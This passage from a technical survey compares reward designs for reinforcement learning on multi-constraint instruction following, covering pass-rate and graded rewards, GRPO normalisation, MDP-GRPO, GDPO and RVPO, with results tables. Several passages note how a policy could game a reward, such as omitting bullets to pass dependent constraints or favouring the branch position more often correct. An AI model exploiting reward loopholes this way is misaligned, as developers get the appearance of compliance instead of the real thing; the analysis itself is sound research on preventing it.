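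The composting prompt shows a weakness of this rule when the scores are yes-or-no verdicts. If length and bullet points are essential, the keyword and the opening letters have equal weights, and $\delta$ is 0.1, a failed essential constraint counts as $0.1/1.1 \approx 0.09$.

| Response | Essential factor $B$ | Average of the others $U$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
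| C | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

D meets both essential constraints but gets a lower reward than C, which breaks both, because D's zero on the remaining constraints reduces its reward to zero. A floor under $U$ would fix this. The problem is less likely in SearchLLM, whose verifiers give finer scores on more criteria.

In a live test on RedNote, SearchLLM scored 1.03% higher than the existing system on the platform's measure of answers that users read, and users repeated their searches 2.81% less often. The test compared complete systems, so the share of the improvement that came from the gate is unknown.

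### Constraints that depend on one another

All these rules treat the verdicts as independent, but some constraints only make sense if the response meets another one. Suppose the composting prompt had a fifth constraint, that the third bullet point must mention worms. Response C has no bullet points. Its pass rate is 2/5 if the checker counts the new constraint as met because no third bullet breaks it, 1/4 if the checker leaves the constraint out, and 1/5 if the checker counts it as failed.

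Counting it as met is risky in training because, with several rules about the content of the bullets, a policy could earn more by writing no bullets. The all-pass reward avoids this problem, since C fails the bullet-point constraint and earns 0 either way.

ComplexBench, a benchmark of 1,150 instructions, counts such constraints as failed. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, built it because earlier benchmarks mostly averaged their verdicts and ignored such dependencies. They distinguish several ways to combine constraints. "And" requires a response to meet them all at once. "Chain" sets tasks to complete in order, each with its own constraints. "Selection" makes the constraints depend on a condition, and any of these structures can contain another. Annotators wrote a yes-or-no question for each constraint and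 each combination. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), which uses the benchmark to study the effect of reasoning on instruction following, spells out the scoring: a failed prerequisite automatically fails every constraint that depends on it. If $P(k)$ is the set of constraint $k$'s prerequisites, the adjusted verdict is

$$\tilde{c}_k = c_k \prod_{j \in P(k)} \tilde{c}_j ,$$

and the score is the share of adjusted verdicts equal to 1.

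As a reward, this rule would give prerequisites extra weight. If four other constraints depended on the bullet points, a response with no bullets would fail all five constraints, which seems fair. The rule is harsh, however, on a response with two bullets instead of three, which would also fail a constraint on its first bullet if the developer had made that constraint depend on the exact count. The developer therefore has to decide which prerequisites each constraint needs.

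For selection, the checker must also know which constraints apply. One ComplexBench example asks for a description of a painting, in English if the painting shows an animal and in Chinese if not. The painting is the *Mona Lisa*, so the description should be in Chinese, and even a fluent English one follows the wrong branch. Wen, Ke and colleagues edited the conditions so that the correct branch appears equally often in each position. Training data would need the same balance, or a policy could earn reward by favoring the position that is more often correct.

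Dependencies are common in professional work. Wen, Ke and colleagues examined 300 everyday and 300 professional requests from an online chat service and found selection and nested structures mainly in the professional ones. Most prompts in ComplexConstraints, a newer benchmark from the data company Surge AI, contain dozens of interdependent constraints.

The reward formulas of IF-RLVR, RLVC and VISA have no term for dependencies. Yang and colleagues instead train on dependencies by putting the dependent steps inside a single constraint. For example, a prompt could ask for as many bullet points as there are planets in the solar system, minus five. The policy has to recall a fact and do a subtraction before writing its three bullets, but the checker tests only the final response and returns one verdict. These verdicts go into a plain average, and a separate judge scores the reasoning. Their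 8-billion-parameter model fully satisfied 37.2% of the prompts in their own test after supervised fine-tuning and 51.9% after reinforcement learning. This gain can't be credited to the average alone, because the reward also included the reasoning score and a bonus for beating a stronger model.

### What the plain average achieved in RECAST

Guo and colleagues tested the pass-rate reward on prompts with unusually many constraints. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on example responses from their dataset with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then applied RLVC for 200 training steps with 16 responses per prompt. Their test has four levels, which use 5, 10, 15 and all of a prompt's available constraints. Each level keeps the constraints of the level before. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the response met every constraint.

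| Constraints per prompt | Llama, SFT | Llama, RLVC | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RLVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| All | 4.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

In Guo and colleagues' own results, RLVC made Llama worse on prompts with 5 constraints and Qwen worse on those with 10 and 15, although they write that it improves performance at every level. Averaged over the four levels, full compliance rose by 1.75 points for Llama and 0.5 points for Qwen. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 prompts per level. With that many prompts, a score near 10% has a standard error of about two points, and Qwen's decline at 10 constraints is a difference of one prompt. Most of the individual gains and losses could therefore be due to chance.

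The improvement came mainly from code-checked constraints, although these make up only about a third of the reward. On prompts with 15 constraints, the share of Llama's responses that met every code-checked constraint rose from 6.0% to 11.5%. On prompts with all constraints, Qwen's share rose from 5.0% to 11.0%. The share of responses that met every judged constraint changed by at most 2.5 points at any level. During training, that share rose from 54.0% to 57.5% in the first 100 steps and then fell to 55.5%, while the share that met every code-checked constraint rose from 4.8% to 10.9% over the whole run.

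Results on other benchmarks were more consistent. On FollowBench, which adds constraints to a prompt step by step, RLVC raised the share of fully satisfied prompts from 57.1% to 61.8% for Llama and from 59.6% to 63.2% for Qwen. On IFEval, both models gained about one point or less. *VISA* reports a less favourable result for the same reward. On 300 image prompts with several output constraints, its 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.7 before training, 67.2 after supervised fine-tuning and 66.9 after reinforcement learning.

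These experiments compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and neither includes a run with the all-pass reward on the same prompts, so they can't show whether averaging the verdicts works better than multiplying them.

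## Giving credit for near misses on a single constraint

The aggregation rules above mostly start from verdicts of 1 or 0. If the limit is 120 words, a 125-word response and a 400-word response both get 0, although the first needs only a small cut. A graded reward replaces that 0 with a number that shrinks as the response gets further from satisfying the constraint. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, recommends continuous rewards wherever possible, because the most frequent failure it describes was a yes-or-no reward that gave the policy no direction for improvement.

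### From a measurement to a score

ScopeIF's graded reward covers many kinds of constraint. The verifier already reports a measured value and a permitted range for each item it checks, and Wen and colleagues turn these into a score in five steps.

1. Split the constraint into a scope, a target and a range. The scope is the part of the response that the constraint governs, the target is the thing to measure there, and the range is the set of permitted values. For "every title has exactly eight words", the scope is each title, the target is its word count, and the range runs from 8 to 8.
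2. Measure the target in each of the $M$ segments in the scope, here the titles. If segment $j$ has the value $a_j$ and its range runs from $l_j$ to $u_j$, the deviation is $d_j = \max(l_j - a_j,\; a_j - u_j,\; 0)$.
3. Divide the deviation by a scale $s_j$, so that errors in words and errors in bullet points become comparable: $v_j = d_j / s_j$.
4. Convert the result to a score with exponential decay, $r_j = e^{-\alpha v_j}$, where $\alpha = 3$. A segment within its range scores 1.
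5. Take the geometric mean of the segment scores:

$$g = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{M} r_j\right)^{1/M} = \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} v_j\right).$$

The scale in step 3 has a large effect on the score. For "exactly 120 words", the scale is 120, so a 125-word response scores $e^{-0.125} \approx 0.88$ and a 400-word response scores $e^{-7} \approx 0.001$. For a constraint with an upper limit, Wen and colleagues use the midpoint of the permitted range as the scale. "At most 120 words" allows anything from 0 to 120, so its scale is 60, and the same responses score 0.78 and 0.0000008. If there is only a minimum, the scale is the minimum itself, so a 115-word response to "at least 120 words" scores 0.88, which is higher than the 0.78 for a response five words over the maximum.

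Missing by one loses more credit when the target count is small. A response with two bullet points instead of three scores $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The scale never falls below 1, so a response with one comma when it should have none scores $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$.

The right-hand side of the formula in step 5 shows that taking the geometric mean is the same as averaging the deviations before applying the decay. The constraint scores 0.93 if one of ten titles has ten words instead of eight, and 0.47 if all ten do. A plain verdict would be 0 for both responses. Because deviations have no upper limit, one 80-word title among nine perfect ones lowers the score to 0.07.

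### Keeping near misses from outweighing successes

Averaging the graded scores over all the constraints, with 1 for each constraint met, can make several near misses worth more than a constraint fully met. Suppose two new responses to the composting prompt each have eight sentences. Response E meets the keyword and bullet-point constraints, but it has 125 words and one sentence repeats an earlier opening letter. Response F meets the first three constraints, but all its sentences start with the same letter. Suppose also that the checker scores constraint (d) by counting a deviation of 1 for each sentence that repeats an earlier opening letter.

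| Response | Constraints met | Scores of the failed constraints | Plain average | Hierarchical reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | 0.78 and 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| F | 3 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The plain average favours E, which meets fewer constraints. Wen and colleagues prevent this with a hierarchical formula. If a response meets $m$ of $n$ constraints, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set it fails, the reward is

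$$R = \frac{1}{n}\left(m + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}} g_i\right),$$

and the second term is 0 if the response fails nothing. A failed constraint has at least one segment outside its range. That segment scores below 1 and no other segment scores above 1, so $g_i < 1$. Exponentials are positive, so $g_i > 0$. The mean of the failed scores therefore lies between 0 and 1, which gives

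$$\frac{m}{n} < R < \frac{m+1}{n}$$

as long as the response fails something. A response with $m+1$ constraints met scores at least $(m+1)/n$, so near misses can never lift a response above one that meets more constraints.

This order is debatable, because many users would prefer E, which needs only two small edits, to a text in which every sentence starts with the same letter. But the order matches the usual test scores, which count only constraints that are fully met.

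The hierarchy also makes no difference when a response fails only one constraint, because the formula then reduces to the plain average. A response that meets the other three constraints and has 121 words scores 0.99, almost the same as a perfect one. A developer who cares mainly about full compliance could add a separate bonus for it.

### What the finer reward added in training

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 16,968 prompts with 1 to 12 constraints. Every run used the same prompts, the same verifier and eight responses per prompt, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward better than most. The average score in the table weights four benchmarks equally: IFEval, IFBench, IFHierBench (whose constraints often apply to parts of a response) and Wen and colleagues' own test of 1,000 prompts. Full compliance is the share of prompts in that last test whose response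 met every constraint.

| Reward | Average, 4B | Full compliance, 4B | Average, 8B | Full compliance, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 42.2 | 7.2 |
| All-pass | 47.3 | 10.5 | 49.4 | 14.2 |
| Pass-rate | 50.0 | 12.8 | 53.3 | 17.7 |
| Graded, plain average | 51.6 | 14.1 | 53.5 | 16.0 |
| Graded, hierarchical | 52.8 | 15.3 | 55.2 | 19.6 |

The hierarchical graded reward had the best average for both models. It beat the pass-rate reward by 2.8 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one. For the 8B model, grading without the hierarchy added almost nothing to the average, and full compliance fell from 17.7% to 16.0%. This drop fits the worry about near misses, although each of the two percentages has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

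Some individual scores break the pattern. On IFHierBench, the graded reward without the hierarchy did best on full compliance for the 4B model (20.7%, against 18.8% with the hierarchy) and on constraint-level accuracy for the 8B model (38.6% against 36.6%). On IFBench, the 4B model met slightly more constraints after training with the all-pass reward than with the pass-rate reward. The 8B model met fewer arithmetic constraints, such as making the third paragraph exactly twice as long as the second, with the graded reward (33.4%) than with the pass-rate reward (37.4%), even though there is an obvious way to measure numerically how far a response is from meeting them.

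Wen and colleagues argue that a graded reward helps most when a constraint governs many segments, because a perfect result is then rare. Their results mostly support this. For constraints on the whole response, the graded reward raised accuracy over the pass-rate reward by 2.5 points for the 4B model and 0.8 for the 8B. For nested scopes, such as the last sentence of every paragraph, the gains were 7.6 and 5.2 points. But for constraints on every unit of one kind, such as every sentence, the 8B model gained only 1.0 point, less than we would expect from their argument.

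A finer reward may help training by producing fewer ties. Eight responses form 28 pairs. The all-pass reward has only two possible values, so at least 12 pairs must tie. With four constraints, the pass-rate reward has five possible values, so at least three pairs must tie. A graded reward need not produce any ties. In training, the share of tied pairs fell sharply from the all-pass to the pass-rate reward and again to the graded reward, and these differences lasted throughout. Random noise would also break ties, so having fewer of them helps only if the extra distinctions are worth learning.

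### Rewards for output length

Length is the constraint with the most obvious distance, and developers have tried several formulas for it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, subtract the relative error from 1 and stop at 0. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) applies exponential decay to the relative error, which is ScopeIF's formula for an exact target with $\alpha = 1$. Fujikoshi and Okadome (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Reward Functions*, use a decay of 1% per word, whatever the target. For a target of exactly 120, the formulas give these rewards:

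| Formula | Length 125 | Length 240 | Length 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeIF, $e^{-3d/120}$ | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| LARFT, $\max(0,\, 1 - d/120)$ | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic-guided summarization, $e^{-d/120}$ | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Fujikoshi and Okadome, $e^{-0.01d}$ | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Fujikoshi and Okadome ran the most direct test of yes-or-no rewards against distance-based ones. They trained two models with about 1 billion parameters to summarise news articles at a requested length, changing only the reward between runs. The first reward was 1 if the summary met the length constraint and 0 if it didn't. The second, a linear penalty, subtracted one point for every word outside the permitted range. The other two, one linear and one exponential, also penalised summaries that met a limit but stayed far from it, because a 30-word summary is a poor answer to "within 100 words". The table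 shows the percentage of English summaries from Llama-3.2-1B that met the constraint, with 200 test prompts for each kind of constraint.

| Constraint | Before training | Yes-or-no | Linear penalty | Exponential, with closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| About (within 10%) | 9.5 | 23.5 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Within | 99.0 | 95.5 | 96.5 | 61.5 |
| More than | 28.5 | 73.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
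| Between | 33.0 | 56.5 | 83.0 | 64.5 |
| All | 34.1 | 49.9 | 70.5 | 61.2 |

For "exactly" constraints, the average error fell from 37 words to 6 under the linear penalty, while the share of exact hits rose only to 8%. A model can hardly learn this constraint from a yes-or-no reward, because if it succeeds 0.5% of the time, a group of four responses contains a success only about 2% of the time.

The low figure for "within" in the last column follows from the reward formula. With a limit of 100 words, a valid 70-word summary earns 0.90, while an invalid 105-word summary earns 0.95. The policy therefore learned to write close to the limit and often went over it. ScopeIF's reward can't score an invalid summary above a valid one, because every length inside the range scores 1. The second model, Gemma-3-1b, did not show the same overall loss, meeting 57.4% of the English constraints with the exponential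 reward and 57.1% with the linear penalty. Fujikoshi and Okadome trained each model only once per setting, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the yes-or-no reward did worse than all three distance-based rewards for both models, in English and in Japanese.

Developers also use length rewards to control how long a model reasons before it answers. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that ended with an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens." A correct answer earned 1 point, and each token of deviation from the target subtracted 0.0003, so a miss of 100 tokens reduced the reward by 0.03 whether the target was 500 or 4,000. On mathematics, the average length came within about 3% of the target. This figure understates the typical error, because responses that are too long offset those that are too short. On other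 kinds of test, the error was 20–40%. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) uses the same penalty with a few fixed targets, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, to make the task easier to learn.

To enforce a maximum length, Aggarwal and Welleck gradually lower the reward for a correct answer as the response gets longer, and an answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5. They write that GRPO needs this gradual penalty for its gradient, though strictly GRPO never differentiates the reward and only needs rewards to differ within a group. A sharp cutoff would still work when a group has responses on both sides of the limit, but it would give no guidance when every response is too long.

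Training a model with a length reward alone can make it worse at following other constraints. Zhang and colleagues trained four models this way. Llama-3.1-8B's length deviation on LIFEBench fell from 41.1 to 19.7, but its IFEval score also fell, from 85.9 to 73.4. The other three models' IFEval scores changed by less than three points, and one improved slightly. When the researchers also trained the Llama model to count the words in its own responses, it scored 81.4 on IFEval and controlled length better than with the length reward alone.

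### Constraints without a natural distance

Some constraints are either met or not. For "the response must be valid JSON", ScopeIF measures compliance as 1 or 0 and requires a 1. Every failure therefore scores $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$, whether the response lacks one bracket or contains no JSON. Counting the characters needed to repair the JSON would distinguish these failures, but a program that reads the response would reject both. *RL-Struct* (2025) keeps validity as a yes-or-no check and adds a separate, finer score for structure.

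The parts of a structure are easier to grade. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives partial credit for JSON keys by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of keys in both the expected and actual sets divided by the number in either. If a prompt asks for "title", "steps" and "tools" and the response has "title", "steps" and "notes", the overlap is 2/4. This treats every key as equally important, but the missing key may be the only one the next program needs.

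In other cases the developer has to decide how to measure the distance. *Smooth Operator* (2026) trains models that answer questions about images, and gives half credit for a direction next to the correct one. That answer is off by 45 degrees when there are eight possible directions and by 90 degrees when there are four, but it gets the same credit. The developer also has to choose a measure for constraint (d) of the composting prompt. A checker could count the sentences that repeat an opening letter or the pairs of sentences that share one, and the two counts can rank the same responses differently.

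Tone and style have no agreed unit of measurement. The classifier probabilities that Ren and colleagues use as rewards for judged constraints don't measure how close a response is to meeting the constraint, even though they look like graded scores. A value of 0.5 may come from a half-friendly response, or from a very friendly one written in a style that was rare in the classifier's training data.

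## What group comparison does to fractional rewards

With a yes-or-no reward, the advantages in a GRPO group depend only on how many responses succeeded. Fractional rewards allow many more patterns of advantages, and some of them push the policy in directions the developer did not intend.

The four responses to the composting prompt have pass-rate rewards of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.5, and their standard deviation is

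$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25^2 + 0^2 + (-0.25)^2 + 0^2}{4}} \approx 0.177 .$$

| Response | Constraints met | Pass-rate reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (a), (b), (c) | 0.75 | +0.25 | +1.41 |
| B | (a), (b) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | (d) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −1.41 |
| D | (a), (c) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The update makes A more likely and C less likely, while B and D contribute nothing. C is the only response that satisfies constraint (d), but its advantage of −1.41 also applies to the words that open its sentences, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat that success. In this group, the pass-rate reward therefore reinforces the first three constraints at the expense of the fourth. The all-pass reward would have left the policy unchanged, because all four responses score 0 under it.

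When a group's rewards are not all equal, dividing by the standard deviation also makes the squares of its advantages average 1. Each such group therefore has the same total weight in the update, whether its responses differ by one constraint or by ten.

### Groups without a signal

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call this a silent group. For a yes-or-no reward that a response earns with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is silent with probability

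$$p^G + (1-p)^G .$$

Suppose a prompt has five constraints and the policy meets each one half the time, independently. A response then meets all five with probability $0.5^5$, or about 3.1%, and about 78% of groups of eight contain no full success. The all-pass reward provides no training signal in those groups. The pass-rate reward provides no signal only if all eight responses meet the same number of constraints, which happens in about one in 5,500 groups.

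Real policies vary much less from one response to the next. Yamashita and colleagues sampled groups of responses from small Qwen3 models before training and counted how many of the groups would produce an update under each reward.

| Prompts | Responses per group | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFM5, one to five constraints | 16 | 17.7% | 47.7% |
| MulDimIF, one to eight constraints | 16 | 43.0% | 74.8% |
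| MathIF, a maths problem with one to three constraints | 8 | 26.4% | 75.5% |

The pass-rate reward produced an update far more often, but on IFM5 it still produced none for just over half the groups. About a third of those groups needed no update, because all 16 responses met every constraint. The rest probably occur because the policy consistently meets some constraints and fails others. If it meets constraints (a), (b) and (c) 99% of the time each and constraint (d) 1% of the time, then in about 72% of groups of eight responses, every response fails (d) and nothing else. Neither reward produces an update from those groups, even though the policy almost always fails (d).

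Sampling more responses per problem reduces the share of silent groups, in which every response receives the same reward, but only slowly. Using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, as would 17% of groups of 64. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples replacements. In a simulation with one adjustable parameter per problem, this raised success on the hardest problems fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as much sampling.

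### Three faults of standardised rewards

Silent groups are one of three faults that Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues identify in GRPO with the pass-rate reward. Another is that dividing by the standard deviation inflates small differences. Suppose a prompt has ten constraints, and seven of eight responses meet nine of them while the eighth meets all ten. The perfect response has an advantage of +2.65 and the others have −0.38 each. The advantages would be the same if the other seven had met no constraints. The eighth response gets the same +2.65 even if its perfect score is a checker's mistake.

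This inflation is much more limited for yes-or-no rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training language models to recommend items, proves that with groups of eight the scaling of such rewards varies by a factor of at most 1.51. For rewards that move in steps of $1/n$, the scaling can, in the worst case, inflate a single difference $n$-fold. One training run with fractional rewards drifted far from its starting model after about 850 steps, but another, with a control on length, trained normally.

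Leaving out the division would remove the inflation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) does this for graded rewards, because the groups {0, 0.5, 1} and {0.45, 0.5, 0.55} would otherwise have nearly the same advantages. In its comparison, rewards rose faster and peaked higher without the division.

Subtracting the mean also discards the absolute level of the rewards. If three responses meet all four of a prompt's constraints and a fourth meets three, the advantages are +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. The advantages are the same if three responses meet one constraint and the last meets none, so a response that fails three of its four constraints gains as much probability as one that meets all four.

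It is debatable whether this is a fault. Bay and Yearick explain that subtracting a baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. A response that meets one constraint is also better than a response that meets none, so it makes sense to favour it until the policy produces something better.

### What the MDP-GRPO repairs achieved

Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues propose three main changes, which together make up MDP-GRPO.

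1. Sample the responses in a group at different temperatures, such as 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Higher temperatures make unlikely words more likely, so the responses differ more and fewer groups are silent.
2. Add a second advantage that compares each response with a fixed standard instead of the group. The standard is an imaginary response that meets each of $K$ constraints with probability 0.5. For a pass-rate reward $r_i$, the second advantage is

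$$\delta_i = 2\sqrt{K}\,(r_i - 0.5).$$

3. Pass both advantages through an S-shaped function that keeps them between −2 and +1.25, then combine them, usually with a weight of 0.8 on the ordinary advantage and 0.2 on $\delta_i$. Negative advantages count for more than positive ones of the same size, an idea taken from Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people feel losses more strongly than gains.

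They also try a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model when an advantage is negative.

For the composting responses, the second and third changes reduce A's advantage from +1.41 to +0.98 but move C's from −1.41 to −1.56, so training discourages C's success on constraint (d) slightly more. The fixed standard also reinforces failing (d) when every response in a group fails only that constraint, because each response meets three of four constraints and gets an advantage of about +0.17.

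Raising the standard would avoid this. In one experiment, the researchers set it halfway between the group's mean and a perfect score, but the policy moved far from its starting point and earned less reward than with ordinary GRPO. Doubling the fixed standard's weight also moved the policy further without a matching gain in reward.

The main experiments trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B on 3,000 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows prompt-level accuracy on IFEval, 500 prompts written for the study, and FollowBench.

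| Training | Gemma, IFEval | Gemma, own test | Gemma, FollowBench | Llama, IFEval | Llama, own test | Llama, FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 18.8 | 52.9 | 46.8 | 20.8 | 59.8 |
| GRPO | 62.4 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 58.5 | 24.8 | 58.9 |
| Mixed temperatures | 63.7 | 29.6 | 53.7 | 59.1 | 24.6 | 59.9 |
| Fixed standard | 64.7 | 32.6 | 56.1 | 62.5 | 24.9 | 58.9 |
| Shaping | 65.8 | 30.6 | 56.1 | 61.3 | 23.6 | 57.6 |
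| Fixed standard and shaping | 64.3 | 33.4 | 59.7 | 60.4 | 25.4 | 59.2 |
| All three (MDP-GRPO) | 64.1 | 32.8 | 57.4 | 59.8 | 25.2 | 59.1 |

MDP-GRPO beats ordinary GRPO on all six scores, but leaving out its mixed temperatures improves all six further. With only four responses per prompt, however, adding mixed temperatures to the other two changes raised all six scores. This fits the purpose of mixed temperatures, since small groups are more likely to provide no training signal.

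MDP-GRPO improved on GRPO mostly with Gemma. With Llama, it gained 0.4 points on the researchers' own test and 0.2 on FollowBench, well within the standard error of about two points for a test of 500 prompts. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both models scored within 0.1 points of their GRPO versions.

### Normalising each constraint separately

MDP-GRPO still starts from one pass rate per response, whereas GDPO calculates an advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDPO* that adding the rewards first hides real differences. For example, with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 when one response earns neither reward and the other earns one (dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ inside the standard deviation). GRPO gives the same advantages when the other response earns both rewards, but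 GDPO doubles them to −1.41 and +1.41.

For $K$ constraints, GDPO standardises the verdicts on each constraint across the group and adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{c_{i,k} - \operatorname{mean}(c_{1,k},\dots,c_{G,k})}{\operatorname{std}(c_{1,k},\dots,c_{G,k})} .$$

It then normalises these sums over the whole batch of prompts, so that having more rewards does not make the updates larger. *MO-GRPO* (2025) had already normalised rewards separately, because when GRPO adds rewards before normalising them, those that vary most within the group have the most influence on the advantage.

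The table applies GDPO to the composting responses, with the average in place of the sum and before the batch step.

| Response | (a) length | (b) keyword | (c) bullets | (d) letters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.58 | +1 | +1 | −0.58 | +0.5 |
| B | +0.58 | +1 | −1 | −0.58 | 0 |
| C | −1.73 | −1 | −1 | +1.73 | −0.5 |
| D | +0.58 | −1 | +1 | −0.58 | 0 |

C earns +1.73 for being the only response to meet constraint (d), but loses the same amount for being the only one over the word limit. It still comes last, by the same relative margin as under GRPO. If C had also stayed within the limit, it would have met two constraints and tied with B and D on the pass rate, but under GDPO it would have scored −0.07, against −0.14 for each of them. Separate normalisation thus gives some extra credit for rare successes, but not enough to keep a response that fails every other constraint from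 coming last.

*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that, in general, adding the rewards before normalising always gives responses with equal totals equal advantages, whereas normalising each reward separately usually gives them different advantages. B and D are an exception because the keyword and bullet-point constraints each split the group in half.

In the first GDPO experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and the other was 1 if the output had the required format. Over five runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, while correct formatting averaged 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 points and formatting by 0.6 points over GRPO.

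In another test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained using GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Its accuracy was 29.3%, close to the result with ordinary GRPO, but none of its output had the correct format. This probably happened because the division gives full weight to groups whose responses differ only in format, and without it the much larger differences in the correctness reward dominate training. The result is strong evidence against just removing the division when rewards have different scales.

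The mathematics experiments rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on AIME, a competition for secondary-school students.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Over limit, GRPO | Over limit, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
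| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Before training, between 71% and 92% of responses were over the limit. GRPO and GDPO both fixed this but reduced accuracy, GDPO by less. On four other mathematics tests, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in seven of twelve comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one.

Separate normalisation did not stop the policy from learning the easier reward first. With either method, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. For the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed the share of long responses. A conditional reward, which gave credit for length only if the answer was correct, had a clearer effect. With GDPO, it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of responses over the length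 limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

These experiments combine only two or three rewards, and the benefit has not clearly carried over to prompts with many constraints. When Yamashita and colleagues used GDPO as a baseline on IFM5, it did about as well as GRPO with the pass-rate reward. *What Broke & Why* describes four failed variants of GDPO, the first with five rewards. It attributes the failures to separate normalisation diluting the correctness reward, but one variant was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the experiments did not isolate the effect of normalisation.

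The separate advantages can also cancel when added, as they do for C's length and opening letters. *GD²PO* (2026) filters out responses whose advantages conflict too strongly and gives less weight to prompts with few responses left. That makes updates more consistent, but such a filter might remove C, the only response in the group that satisfies constraint (d).

### When one constraint pays for another

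Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, object that GDPO still averages, so high scores on some rewards can offset a failure on another. They replace the average of the separate advantages $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$ with a soft minimum, similar to the one that Gao and colleagues used for drug molecules:

$$A = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\beta Z_k}\right).$$

As $\beta$ approaches 0, this becomes GDPO's average. For small values of $\beta$, it is approximately

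$$A \approx \operatorname{mean}(Z) - \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{var}(Z),$$

so of two responses with the same average, the one with more uneven results scores lower. RVPO stands for Reward-Variance Policy Optimization, after this penalty.

With $\beta = 1$, A's score in the composting group falls from +0.5 to +0.26, and B's and D's fall from 0 to −0.31. C has the most uneven results, so its score falls the most, from −0.5 to −1.04. C is the only response with varied opening letters, and it again ranks last.

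The penalty for failing a constraint also depends on how the rest of the group does. A's separate advantage on constraint (d) is only −0.58, because B and D fail it too. C's separate advantage on length is −1.73, because the other responses stay within the limit. If every response failed (d), the scores on that constraint would have no spread, and failing it would add no penalty. RVPO therefore penalizes failures most heavily when they are unusual within the group, and the constraint that the policy fails most often may have little effect on training.

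Montero and colleagues tested RVPO on medical questions with 5 to 17 criteria each, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a response met each criterion. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes for 300 steps, with 16 responses per prompt and five runs per method, then evaluated them on HealthBench's 5,000 questions. The table shows the average score at each run's best checkpoint and at the end of training.

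| Method | 3B best | 3B end | 7B best | 7B end | 14B best | 14B end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, weighted sum of criteria | 0.179 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 0.035 | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| GRPO, one overall judgment | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| GDPO | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
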